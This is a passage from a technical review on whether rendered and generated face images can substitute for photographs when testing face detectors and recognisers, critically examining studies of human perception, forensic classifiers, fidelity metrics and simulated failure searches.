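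The other experiment kept the size at 600 pixels and reduced the contrast, which lowered sensitivity much more than shrinking did. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.03 at full contrast to 0.98 at a tenth of it, and to 0.07, practically chance, at a hundredth. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor's argument might have been stronger for very faint faces than for small ones. The first experiment also showed the same portraits at 600 pixels and full contrast, but d′ there was 1.68. That difference of 0.35 is larger than the entire effect of shrinking from 600 to 100 pixels.

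People can also respond differently to a rendered face than to a photograph without saying that it looks artificial. Crookes, Ewing and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Computer-Generated Faces Tap Face Expertise?*, tested whether people remember and match rendered faces as well as photographed ones. They took or obtained photographs of 80 young men, half Caucasian and half Chinese, and turned each into a 3D head with FaceGen, a program psychologists often use. Students and staff in Australia and Hong Kong studied ten faces at a time and then had to pick them out from ten new ones, with the heads turned by 5 degrees.

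In this task, d′ measures how well people tell faces they have seen before from new ones. For faces of the participants' own race, it was 1.7 to 1.8 with photographs and 1.2 to 1.4 with rendered copies of the same men. With faces generated from scratch in FaceGen, without skin texture, it was 0.7 to 0.8. In a second experiment, participants looked for a target face among nine others. When the target was absent, they correctly said so about 83% of the time with photographs of their own race and 57% with renderings.

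Crookes and colleagues suggest that the rendered faces may lack information people use, especially fine skin texture, that people may have too little practice with such faces, or that people may not treat them as fully human. Only the first explanation predicts that the gap between rendered faces and photographs would close in small images, because shrinking would remove the texture from the photographs too. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because all the faces had 80 pixels between the pupils, compared with roughly 15 in a face 36 pixels wide. The results apply to FaceGen heads of that period, and recognising individuals is harder than noticing that a face is there.

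### Below 100 pixels

The difference between 100 and 36 pixels overstates the gap in face size. Holmes and colleagues measured the longest side of the whole portrait, which shows a person from the neck up, while a detector's minimum refers only to the face. If the face takes up 60% of the longest side, their smallest portraits contain faces of about 60 pixels.

From 200 to 100 pixels, d′ fell by 0.12. If it kept falling by that much with each halving, it would still be about 1.3 for a portrait of 36 pixels. But the decline must eventually become steeper, because a face reduced to a single pixel is only a patch of colour. The experiment doesn't show at what resolution that happens.

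An earlier study, by Farid and Bravo in 2012, did include tiny images. Its portraits were rendered between 2007 and 2010 and shown at 11, 22, 44, 109, 218 and 436 pixels. Holmes and colleagues report that its observers had a d′ of 2.46, compared with 1.64 in their own study, with almost the same bias. They attribute the difference to better graphics in the newer renderings. Observers recognised 75.5% of the older renderings at 109 pixels, and 52.3% of the newer ones at 100 pixels.

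For the comparison, Holmes reproduces the older results only at the three larger sizes. The thesis also gives a slightly different average d′, 2.32, and describes it as fairly constant across resolutions. With the reported bias, this corresponds to recognising about 78% of renderings, which is close to the results at the larger sizes (75.5% at 109 pixels and a little over 80% at best). The average probably leaves out the images of 11 to 44 pixels, so it cannot be used as evidence that people could still tell renderings from photographs at those sizes. If people did fail to tell them apart at 44 pixels, that result would be easier to interpret with newer renderings.

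Most other research on very small faces is about identifying the person. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes one test in which people compared a sharp photograph with a pixelated one that was 20, 14 or 8 pixels across the face, and adds a larger test of its own with 320 pairs and 100 participants. Both images in each pair are photographs, so the results don't show whether people can tell renderings from photographs.

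The closest recent attempt to answer this is *Avatars versus the people* by Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann (2025). They photographed 40 people, scanned their heads in 3D in the same session, and turned the scans into avatars with a fast renderer of the kind used for real-time graphics. Fifty participants saw each image in a sharp version of 500 by 500 pixels and a degraded version. The researchers degraded the photographs by shrinking them to 50 by 50 pixels and enlarging them again, but degraded the avatars by removing detail from the 3D mesh and skin texture before rendering them at full size.

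Participants called both photographs and renderings "avatar" more often when the images were degraded. Shrinking can therefore make a photograph look artificial as well as make a rendering look real. But Nasser Oesterreich and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may have introduced differences of their own, so the condition doesn't show whether people can tell a small rendering from a photograph of the same size.

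The sharp images better show how good ordinary avatars have become. Participants classified 87.4% of them correctly one at a time, and 94.1% when the photograph and avatar of the same person appeared side by side. The researchers take this to mean that direct comparison makes the task easier. Signal detection theory predicts nearly the same gain with no change in sensitivity, because a pair gives the observer two images to judge. An unbiased observer who is right 87.4% of the time has a d′ of 2.29 and should choose correctly in 95% of pairs. By this measure, the avatars were easier to tell from photographs than the artists' portraits of 2013 to 2015, although the avatars are a decade newer.

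When the same participants first rated the faces for realism, without being told that some were avatars, only 28% mentioned afterwards that they had noticed anything like that. Similarly, a researcher who glances at small renderings and finds them convincing has only weak evidence that they look the same as photographs, because the researcher wasn't looking for differences.

An inexpensive experiment would settle whether people can tell rendered faces from photographs at low resolution. It would show a few hundred observers matched renderings and photographs, shrunk to 36-pixel faces in the same way. Holmes and colleagues spent $125 per experiment on payments to observers, not counting platform fees.

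### Generated faces pass more easily

The word "indistinguishable" fits some generated faces much better than it fits the rendered portraits. In *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, Farid summarises his 2022 study with Sophie Nightingale. They showed 315 people 128 faces, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Average accuracy was 48.2%, and participants favoured neither answer, which gives a d′ of about −0.1. Another 219 people, who were trained and told after each face whether they were right, reached 59.0%. If they also favoured neither answer, their d′ was about 0.5, less than a third of what untrained observers achieved with the rendered portraits.

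The difference probably comes from how the images are made. A GAN trains its image generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs, so the generator is trained to remove any visible difference the second network detects. A graphics artist has no such automatic correction and has to get skin, hair and light right one by one.

People can judge generated faces to be real more often than photographs. In *More Real than Real* (Lago, Pasquini and colleagues, 2021), 600 people rated faces for three seconds each. They judged StyleGAN2 faces real 68% of the time and photographs 52% of the time. People therefore respond to a difference between the two but misread it, so the generated faces are not strictly indistinguishable from photographs. All the faces were Caucasian, and people recognised 80% of the faces from a 2017 GAN as synthetic.

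Images from newer generators are not uniformly harder to tell from photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants classified 54% of portraits correctly. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), they correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs, a d′ of about 1.35. That collection also included full bodies and posed groups, which give a generator more chances to make mistakes. Accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%.

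The argument for rendered heads still fails despite this. A tester who switches to generated faces for their realism loses the explicit 3D scene, and so can no longer be certain that only one property has changed.

### Thirty-six pixels is a minimum

Even if people could not tell rendered faces from photographs at 36 pixels, that would apply only to the smallest faces a detector accepts. Microsoft's service accepted faces of up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. In a phone picture 4,000 pixels wide, a 36-pixel face takes up less than 1% of the width, and the person is roughly a dozen metres away. A face that takes up a quarter of the width is 1,000 pixels wide. McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor do not report how large the virtual head was in the images they sent to the services.

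The argument could also extend to large faces. Some detectors scan shrunken copies of an image with a small window of fixed size, so they may find a large face in a copy where it is only a few dozen pixels wide. Fine skin texture would hardly affect such a detector, whatever the size of the face. But the companies had not published enough detail to show whether their services worked this way, and a detector can also combine coarse and fine information.

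A tester can shrink the renderings to 36 pixels before sending them to the detector, so that their resolution matches the argument about low-resolution faces. The results then apply only to distant faces in the background, and a detector that misses a dark-skinned face at that size may still detect the same face in a selfie.

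## Can a classifier tell them apart, and does that spoil the test?

Even if people could not tell a small rendered face from a photograph, a face detector might still respond to traces of rendering that they miss. Image forensics researchers have studied such traces for two decades, training classifiers to separate renderings from photographs, mostly to expose forgeries.

### What forensic classifiers pick up

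Quan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Natural and Computer-Generated Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked with 800 renderings from 40 computer graphics websites and 795 photographs from Google's image search. They resized every picture so that its shorter side had 512 pixels, cut square crops from it, and trained a network to label each crop as rendered or photographed. To classify a whole picture, they took a majority vote over 29 of its crops. Larger crops gave better results:

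| Crop size in pixels | Pictures classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 240 × 240 | 93.20% |
| 180 × 180 | 92.70% |
| 120 × 120 | 88.66% |
| 60 × 60 | 88.41% |
| 30 × 30 | 83.63% |

The last figure is the accuracy of a vote over 29 crops, not the accuracy on a single 30-pixel image. Together, the crops contain as many pixels as one image of about 160 by 160, and voting is more accurate than classifying a single crop. Even at 240 by 240 pixels, the network classified only about 85% of single crops correctly.

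Rahmouni, Nozick and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Computer Graphics from Natural Images Using Convolution Neural Networks*, considered the renderings in that 2004 collection too old to be useful. They instead used 1,800 screenshots from five realistic video games, along with 1,800 photographs. Their network correctly classified 84.8% of individual 100-by-100-pixel tiles, and 93.2% of full images after they combined the tiles.

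Yao, Hu and colleagues (2018) used the same pictures in *Distinguishing Computer-generated Graphics from Natural Images Based on Sensor Pattern Noise*. They reasoned that a camera sensor leaves a characteristic noise pattern in a photograph and a game engine does not, so they passed crops of 650 by 650 pixels through three filters that suppress the picture's content and keep the fine noise. Their network then classified 99.98% of the crops and all of the full images correctly, compared with about 88% of the crops and about 93% of the full images without the filters.

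This task may have been too easy. The photographs were up to 4,900 pixels wide and came straight from raw camera files, while the screenshots were 1,920 pixels wide and had already been compressed. A network could separate the two by resolution and compression without learning anything about rendering. Yao and colleagues repeated the test with more heavily compressed photographs but left the screenshots unchanged, so the network could still have relied on these differences.

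Both renderers and classifiers have improved since then. *Swin Transformer for Robust CGI Images Detection* (2025) tests a newer type of network on images from the collection it was trained on and on images from other collections. The second test matters because a classifier that has learned the quirks of one collection will do badly on another. The paper also describes a 2024 method that needs only a limited set of example images because it builds on CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million captioned images. A tester should assume that a good classifier can recognise most full-size renderings.

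### A crop is not a small picture

A 30-pixel crop from a photograph of a face contains very different information from a whole face shrunk to 30 pixels. If a face 15 cm wide takes up 400 pixels, the crop shows about a centimetre of skin in full detail, including the sensor noise. Shrinking the whole face averages most of that noise away. The near-perfect accuracy of Yao and colleagues depended on fine noise, so there is no reason to expect the same accuracy on shrunken faces.

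Other traces survive resizing better. Quan and colleagues shrank their test pictures until the shorter side had 300 pixels, then enlarged them back to 512. Averaged over the five crop sizes, their network lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, while an older method based on the statistics of neighbouring pixels lost 10. When they forced the network's first layer to use only the finest detail, accuracy fell by about 3 points, so the network was evidently also using coarser structure. Maps of the pixels that mattered most showed unnatural highlights on skin and a shadow with too sharp an edge. Some of these traces could remain visible in a face of 36 pixels, although shrinking a picture from 512 to 300 pixels is a much milder change.

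Researchers have tested classifiers on whole images of about this size, but with generated images rather than rendered ones. Bird and Lotfi's collection *CIFAKE* (2023) contains 60,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels, and 60,000 generated counterparts. Bird and Lotfi made the counterparts with Stable Diffusion at 512 pixels and then shrank them to 32. *CLIP Embeddings for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that a small classifier using CLIP's output still labelled about 95% of the collection's images correctly. In *Addressing Vulnerabilities in AI-Image Detection* (2024), which rebuilt the collection with newer versions of Stable Diffusion, blurring the images cut a network's accuracy from 95.23% to 85.27%.

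Some of that 95% may come from how the images were shrunk. The photographs belong to CIFAR-10, an older collection that others had already reduced to 32 pixels, while Bird and Lotfi shrank the generated images by bilinear interpolation. In some software, this method reads only four of the 256 pixels that each new pixel replaces, which leaves more noise and more jagged edges than averaging does. A classifier could learn to recognise those edges. *VERITAS* (2025) points out that in such small images it is hard to tell whether a distortion comes from the generator or from the low resolution.

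Small size alone evidently does not hide where an image came from, but results for generated frogs and lorries are a poor guide to rendered faces. To test those, someone would have to shrink matched renderings and photographs with the same program and train a classifier to tell them apart.

### Why the classifier's accuracy settles little

If a classifier can tell rendered faces from photographs, their pixels must differ, but a face detector may still give the same answer for both. Developers train face detectors to find faces in noisy, compressed and badly lit pictures, which tends to make their output insensitive to the kind of trace that forensic classifiers use. Such traces could still affect a detector, because changes too small for people to see can alter a neural network's answer, as researchers have known since 2013.

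A classifier could settle the matter only by failing. Suppose a detector misses a share m_R of rendered faces and a smaller share m_P of photographed ones, and both sets contain the same mix of scenes. Anyone could then use the detector itself as a crude classifier, by guessing "rendered" whenever it misses a face. With equal numbers of both kinds, that guess is right with probability ½ + (m_R − m_P)/2. The best possible classifier must do at least as well. If A is its accuracy, then:

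|m_R − m_P| ≤ 2A − 1

If even the best possible classifier did no better than chance (A = 0.5), the two miss rates would be equal. At an accuracy of 55%, they could differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 93%, the limit is 86 points, which is too loose to be useful. When accuracy is high, the two miss rates could therefore be equal, almost completely different, or anywhere in between.

The formula rarely helps in practice because nobody knows the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If one trained network can't separate the images, a better one might. People's failure to tell the images apart is even weaker evidence, since a detector can respond to differences that people don't see.

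### What a test needs instead

A more useful requirement involves the system under test directly. A rendering is faithful enough for a test if the system gives the same output for it as for a photograph of the same scene, ideally for the same reasons. Equal averages don't guarantee this, as an invented example with four matched pairs shows:

| Scene | Photograph | Rendering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facing the camera, bright light | found | found |
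| Facing the camera, dim light | missed | found |
| Turned by 60°, bright light | found | missed |
| Turned by 60°, dim light | missed | missed |

The detector misses half of the faces in each column. In the photographs it misses the faces in dim light, but in the renderings it misses the ones turned to the side. A developer who trusted the renderings would collect more training pictures of turned heads, when the real problem is dim light. The outputs match in two of the four scenes, which is no better than chance. Even the match in the last row is misleading, because dim light causes the miss in the photograph and the angle of the head causes the miss in the rendering.

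Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, write the requirement on outputs as a formula:

D(F(x_s), F(x_r)) ≤ ε

F is the system under test, x_s is the synthetic image, and x_r is a real image of the same scene. D measures how far apart two outputs are, and ε is the tolerance. For a face detector, D could be one minus the intersection over union of the two reported boxes. The requirement depends on F, so a rendering can be good enough for testing one detector but not another.

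### Measuring realism without the system under test

Matched photographs are scarce, so testers often use general measures of realism. One common approach is to pass each image through a pretrained network such as CLIP, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then compare the embeddings of the synthetic images with those of real ones. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, compares the mean and spread of the two sets of embeddings.

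In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) examined how well twelve similarity measures predict the usefulness of synthetic images for training, rather than testing. For 21 synthetic datasets in seven groups, they compared each measure with the published accuracy that models trained on the dataset achieved on real images. No measure was consistently best. The strongest, a measure of perceptual difference called LPIPS, had a correlation of 0.585 with accuracy, and one that counts matching points in two images reached 0.545. Without the group of industrial metal parts, these correlations fell to 0.271 and 0.160. Combining an embedding measure with a point-matching one gave 0.834, but only on the data used to fit the combination. When they fitted it on some groups and applied it to others, the correlation was negative in 19% of cases.

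These results don't carry over directly to testing. Training on crude, wildly varied images can make a detector more robust, but testing on them may produce errors that never occur on photographs. Still, if similarity measures are this unreliable for training, where there is the most evidence about them, a tester has little reason to trust one without checking it against the system under test.

A tester can also judge realism without calculating a distance, by asking vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to each of 40 photographs shot from a car on clear days, so their test images were edited photographs rather than renderings. Two of the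 tools were image-processing libraries that apply fixed rules, such as lowering the brightness for fog. The other four were generative models that edit a picture according to a written instruction.

Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as judges. They accepted an edit if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. They also judged 40 real photographs of each condition. The average acceptance rates were:

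| Condition | Real photographs | Best generative model | Best rule-based library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | at most 19% |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | at most 19% |
| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 15.8% |

Ruck and colleagues conclude that the leading generative models match or exceed real photographs in most conditions, but the comparison is not quite even. The judges saw each edit next to its clear-day original and had to check that nothing else had changed, while they saw the real photographs alone and judged only the weather. This put the edits at a disadvantage. However, Ruck and colleagues suspect that the edits may show heavier weather than the real photographs, some of which show only light rain or patchy snow, and judges find heavy weather easier to accept.

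The judges also differed in how often they accepted edited images. Gemini accepted only 43.8% of the edits, compared with 75.9% for Claude and 72.2% for GPT-4o, although it accepted more of the real photographs (99.4%) than either of them. It may have detected artefacts that the other two missed. Ruck and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human observers, and they recommend using the scores only to rank methods. Every combination of judges they tried ranked the four generative models in the same order.

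For the distances, they fitted a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k to the embeddings of real photographs in each condition k. The distance of an edited image with embedding x from that condition is:

d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

They then subtracted the image's distance to a distribution fitted to all four conditions, so that features common to all road scenes would cancel out. By this measure, too, all the generative models beat the rule-based libraries. But OpenAI's model, which ranked third with the judges, came first, at 46.5 compared with 53.7 for the judges' favourite, Alibaba's Qwen. The measure differed most from the judges' verdicts on night images. Every method's night images, including edits that the judges accepted 95.8% of the time, were at least 65 times as far from the real night photographs as other real night photographs were. Ruck and colleagues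 attribute this to the embeddings, which may mostly reflect overall brightness and colour.

For a tester, the reasons for rejection are as important as the rates. When judges rejected an edit by the rule-based library imgaug, 97.5% of the time the only reason was that the weather looked artificial. For OpenAI's model and Qwen, the only reason was usually that the edit had changed the scene (74.0% and 66.7% of rejections). If an edit removes a pedestrian but the label still includes one, the test will count a correct output as an error. A rendering program avoids this problem because it computes the label from the same scene as the image.

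Ruck and colleagues did not run a driving system on the images, so their experiment can't show whether fog that satisfies the judges affects a pedestrian detector the same way real fog does.

### Does better rendering change the score?

Researchers can test directly whether realism matters by rendering the same test at several levels of quality and comparing the scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with vision-language models in *ENACT*. Their test shows household scenes from a simulated robot's viewpoint. The model has to order either shuffled images to match a list of actions or shuffled actions to match the images. Its score is the share of neighbouring steps it gets right.

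The standard version used ray tracing, which follows the paths of light rays through the scene. Wang and colleagues compared it with a more accurate method called path tracing, with a simpler version that left out reflections and some of the lights, and with images that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 had redrawn to look like real photographs. None of the alternatives significantly changed the score of GPT-5 mini, the main model under test (every p-value was at least 0.2).

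The test could easily have missed moderate effects, because it had only 50 questions for each combination of task and sequence length. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which is plausible, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 7 points, and only differences of about 14 points or more would be significant. The same set-up did detect large effects of the camera. Scores fell significantly with a fisheye lens or a much wider field of view than the standard one, and raising the camera by half a metre lowered scores by 13 points when the model had to order images. For this task, the virtual camera apparently mattered more than the accuracy of the lighting.

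Wang and colleagues also wrote 960 questions about real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace, and gave them to another model, InternVL3.5. They found no significant gap between real and simulated scenes. At most sequence lengths the scores were within a few points of each other, but when the model had to order actions in sequences of four images, it scored 88% on real video and 70% in the simulator. The real videos showed different rooms and objects, so the questions about them may have been easier. That difference also means the similar scores at other lengths are not strong evidence that realism makes no difference.

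We can't assume face detectors are equally insensitive to rendering quality. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the models struggling with reasoning over many steps, not with recognising what is in the images. A face detector doesn't do that kind of reasoning, so small changes in skin or shading may matter more. Wang and colleagues also compared average scores, which can stay the same even when a model gets different questions right, as in the table of four faces.

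### Same output, same reasons?

Safaei and colleagues developed a way to test for the second half of the requirement, that the system gives the same output for the same reasons. They call it decisive-feature fidelity. Their example is a car that turns left in both a real scene and its synthetic copy, but because of a pedestrian in one and a road sign in the other. The method has five steps:

1. Collect matched pairs. Safaei and colleagues used 2,126 pairs from KITTI, a set of driving videos, and Virtual KITTI 2, which contains rendered copies of the same streets, seen from the same camera positions.
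2. Run the system under test on both images, without retraining it.
3. For each image separately, search for the smallest set of pixels that changes the output when a program replaces them with plausible other content. Repeat this from several random starting points and average the results into a map of the decisive regions.
4. Reduce both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculate the mean squared difference between them.
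5. Compare this distance with a threshold. Safaei and colleagues used the value below which 90% or 95% of the distances fell in 1,701 of the pairs, and applied it to the other 425.

They tested three systems, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane markings. Agreement in outputs was a poor guide to agreement in decisive regions. The rank correlation between the two was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane markings, and only the steering correlation differed significantly from zero.

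This fits the idea that a system can give the same output for different reasons, but noise could also explain it. The search for decisive pixels is partly random, and noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else. Averaging over several starts reduces the noise. A tester could measure how much remains by running the whole procedure twice on the same photograph and comparing the two maps.

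The threshold also needs a better basis. Because it comes from the distances between real and rendered images, 90% of the pairs used to set it pass by definition, however bad the renderings are. It would be better to set the threshold from pairs of real images of the same scene, an option Safaei and colleagues mention. A rendering would then pass if it differed from a photograph no more than a second photograph does.

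They also used the distance to improve the synthetic images. A second network learned to adjust the settings of an image generator so that the pixels, the outputs and the decisive regions all came closer to those of the real image. The generator was a diffusion model, so the improved images are generated, not rendered. On the 425 remaining pairs, the average changes were:

| System under test | 90% threshold | Change in output similarity | Change in decisive-feature distance |
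| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering angle | 0.064 | +0.178 | −0.064 |
| Drivable area | 0.570 | +0.208 | −0.025 |
| Lane markings | 0.582 | +0.319 | −0.008 |

Output similarity runs from 0 to 1, so those gains are large. The decisive regions changed much less, except for steering. For lane markings, the improvement is about 1% of the threshold. In one pair examined closely, adjusting the images for output alone cut the output error for the drivable area by 74% but increased the decisive-feature distance by 16%. Including the decisive regions in the adjustment gave the same output error and increased the distance by only 7%. This is the clearest example of outputs becoming more similar while the reasons behind them become less so, but it is a single frame.

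Even a perfect match between two maps would show only that the same parts of the image were decisive, not that the system responded to the same property in them. A detector might rely on the cheeks in both a photograph and a rendering, but use their shading in the photograph and their unnaturally smooth texture in the rendering.

The method also needs a real counterpart for every synthetic image. A test that changes one property of a face usually has none, because no photograph shows the same person with darker skin. For tests that alter a scene on purpose, Safaei and colleagues suggest checking whether the classifier relies on the same regions from one synthetic image to the next. Suppose a detector relies on the eyes and nose until the skin reaches a certain tone, then switches to the outline of the head against the wall. The tester should photograph people in front of similar walls before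 blaming skin tone alone.

McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor invented their virtual head, so they had no photograph of the same person to compare it with. Nasser Oesterreich and colleagues photographed and scanned 40 people, each in a single session, which would provide suitable pairs. A tester could run the same detector on each person's photograph and avatar and count how often the results differ. If the results never differed, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 7% (the 95% upper bound), and the finding would apply only to the poses and lighting in those pictures.

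## Do failures found in rendered images also occur in photographs?

When a system fails on a rendered image, the cause may be the scene or the rendering. *VoLo* (2026), a paper on robots that handle household objects, reports a clear case in which the rendering was the cause. The object detector GroundingDINO often missed or mislabeled mugs, plates and baskets in images from simulators built on MuJoCo, which has simple graphics, but it could handle images from a path tracer. Its failures on the MuJoCo images are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a real kitchen.

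A tester needs to know what share of the failures found in renderings also occur in photographs, and what share of the failures in photographs testing with renderings would find. The two shares can be very different. If a simulator reproduces only the most obvious failures, nearly all the failures it finds will also occur in photographs, but it will miss most of the others.

### When a failure should carry over

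Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, wrote down a condition under which failures in a simulator tell us about failures in the real world. Let ρ be the scene parameters of a rendering, and suppose a mapping τ turns them into the matching real conditions, τ(ρ). A head yaw of 40 degrees in the simulator, for instance, corresponds to a person turning their head by 40 degrees. The condition is:

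P( |L(x_s, y_s) − L(x_r, y_r)| < ε ) > θ

Here x_s is an image rendered with the parameters ρ, x_r is a photograph taken under the conditions τ(ρ), and y_s and y_r are the correct answers. L is the loss, which is high when the system does badly. With a small ε and a θ close to 1, the condition requires the two losses to be almost equal nearly every time. The condition involves a probability because two photographs taken under the same known conditions still differ in unspecified ways.

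Ruiz and colleagues call this a moderately strong assumption. It is even stronger for a tester looking for failures, because it has to hold for the settings that fail, not just for most settings. Suppose the losses match for 99% of all rendered faces, and the system fails on one rendered face in a thousand. All of those failures could then be among the 1% where the losses don't match. Searching for high losses makes this more likely, because a badly rendered face can produce a high loss just as a difficult one can.

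There is an older result on moving between two kinds of data, a bound by Ben-David and colleagues from the theory of domain adaptation. For a classifier h with two possible answers, it limits the average error e_p on real data:

e_p(h) < e_q(h) + d₁(q, p) + min{ E_p|g_q − g_p|, E_q|g_q − g_p| }

The first term on the right is the average error on simulated data. The second measures how different the simulated images (q) are from the real ones (p). The third measures how much the correct labels g_q and g_p differ for the same image. This difference should be very small.

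Ruiz and colleagues say this bound does not meet their need because it concerns average error, while they want to know about individual images, and because its proof covers only yes-or-no classification. It is also poorly suited to a failure search because it sets only an upper limit on the real error, and a high simulated error raises that limit. If a system fails on 60% of the simulated images, the real error could still be anywhere from zero to something above 60%. The second term is also large whenever a good classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart, which is usually the case for full-size renderings.

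### A weakness planted on purpose

Ruiz and colleagues tested whether a simulator can reveal a real weakness by deliberately creating a weakness for it to find. They trained one face recogniser on CASIA WebFace, a collection of about 491,000 photographs. For a second, they removed the faces turned far to the left, so about 440,000 photographs remained. For a third, they instead removed the faces turned far to the right, so about 449,000 remained. They counted a face as turned far if it was beyond 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a full profile.

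They then rendered 25 heads with FLAME, a head model derived from 3,800 scans of real people. The recogniser compared a frontal image of each head with a second image of the same head, turned by varying amounts. Since both images show the same person, the similarity of the two templates should be high. For each weakened recogniser, the researchers plotted similarity against yaw and measured the area between its curve and that of the normal recogniser:

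| Yaw of the second image | Trained without left-turned faces | Trained without right-turned faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to −0.5 (far left) | 8.69 | 2.71 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 to 1 (far right) | 4.68 | 8.46 |

Each recogniser did worst on the side that was missing from its training. The table understates this contrast because the middle range is twice as wide as the others. Per degree of yaw, the gap on the missing side was about six times the gap in the middle for both recognisers.

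The result is less clear for faces turned to the right. At a full right profile, the recogniser trained without right-turned faces scored 0.16 lower in similarity than the normal one, but the one trained without left-turned faces also scored 0.10 lower. A tester who didn't know how the second recogniser had been trained might conclude that it had also seen few right-turned faces. It may really be worse at right profiles, because it lost a tenth of its training photographs, all of turned heads. The researchers ran this comparison only on rendered heads, so it can't show whether the same drop would appear in photographs.

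The experiment shows that a rendered test can find a weakness that also occurs in photographs, at least when the weakness is large and the tester varies the right parameter. It doesn't show that every failure on a rendered head would occur in a photograph. Head pose is an unusually easy case. In the supplement to *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (2022), the researchers say they chose it because software can estimate pose from a photograph and because a turn of the head means the same thing in rendered images and photographs. They call checking simulated failures against real data the most challenging part of this line of research and say earlier work had neglected it.

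### Searching for heads that a recogniser gets wrong

The same researchers also built a search for failures. It uses a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, instead of the Bayesian optimisation that McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor used. The "policy" is a bell curve over the scene parameters, with a mean μ that the search learns and a fixed variance of 0.05. The search repeats these steps:

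1. Draw K sets of scene parameters ρ_k from the bell curve.
2. Render a pair of images for each set, one frontal and one in profile, and give them to the recogniser.
3. Stop if the recogniser rejects any pair as showing two different people.
4. Otherwise, shift the bell curve towards the heads with the highest losses, and return to step 1.

If the search adjusts μ directly, the shift in step 4 is proportional to:

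(1/K) Σ (R_k − β)(ρ_k − μ) / 0.05

R_k is the reward for head k, and β is a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose there is one parameter, μ is 0, and the search draws heads at −0.2 and 0.2 with losses of 0.5 and 0.7. If the reward is the loss, β is 0.6 and the formula gives +0.4, so the curve moves towards the harder head. The paper, however, defines the reward as the negative loss and describes the search as maximising it. This would give −0.4 and move the curve towards the easier head. Since the search did find failures, the sign is probably a misprint.

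Unlike Bayesian optimisation, a policy gradient only follows the slope near its current position, so it can handle many more parameters but can also get stuck. According to the supplement, most unsuccessful searches ended at the edge of the permitted range.

In the first experiment, the search could vary 15 parameters for the shape of the head and 15 for its texture, each within two standard deviations of the average. The recogniser was 99.1% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 99% accurate on 100 random heads. Its accuracy was 36% under the search, which Ruiz and colleagues call "adversarial testing".

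The two percentages aren't comparable because the 99% is a share of heads and the 36% is a share of searches. Each search could run for up to 200 iterations and counted as a failure if the recogniser made a single mistake. If one random head in 100 fails, a series of 200 random heads will contain at least one failure 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Random sampling would then have scored 13% if counted the same way, lower than the search's 36%. One failure in 100 is a very rough estimate, but random sampling would match the search even if only one head in 200 failed.

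The second experiment gives better numbers. It varied 62 parameters, 30 for shape, 30 for texture and two for pose, and tested four recognisers. Besides the search, the researchers tried 1,000 heads with uniformly random parameters and 1,000 with parameters drawn from a wide bell curve. The last column below is a calculation from the bell-curve results and estimates how many of 100 series of 200 such heads would contain a failure:

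| Recogniser (training loss and network) | Failures in 1,000 uniform heads | Failures in 1,000 bell-curve heads | Searches that found a failure, of 100 | Bell-curve series with a failure, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 51 | 75 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 43 | 55 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 66 | 99 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 42 | 33 |

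For the first recogniser, Ruiz and colleagues report that their search found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, while uniform sampling found one in 1,000. They call their method 400% more efficient, but its rate of 4.05 failures per thousand is about four times as high, or 300% higher. The comparison also relies on a single failure from uniform sampling. The 95% interval for uniform sampling's true failure rate is 0.03 to 5.6 per thousand, so we can't rule out that it is just as good as the search.

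Sampling from the bell curve found seven failures per thousand heads without any search, and by this estimate it would have done better than the search for three of the four recognisers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the bell curve is so wide that about a third of its values would be outside the permitted range, so its heads were probably more extreme than the others. This suggests that the search succeeds partly because it moves towards extreme heads, which are harder to recognise.

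Some rendered heads may be too extreme to exist in reality. Ruiz and colleagues describe the failures they found as semantically realistic, and each parameter stayed within two standard deviations of its average, but a combination of many values near those limits can still be extremely rare. If the 30 shape parameters vary independently among people and follow normal distributions, fewer than one person in a hundred billion has a head as far from the average as one with all 30 at their limits. The search may not go that far, but it does not favour common combinations over rare ones.

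The stopping rule is another reason for caution. The search stops at the first pair the recogniser rejects, so it tends to return narrow failures, in which the similarity is only slightly below the threshold. A small difference between the rendering's loss and the photograph's is then enough for the recogniser to accept the photograph.

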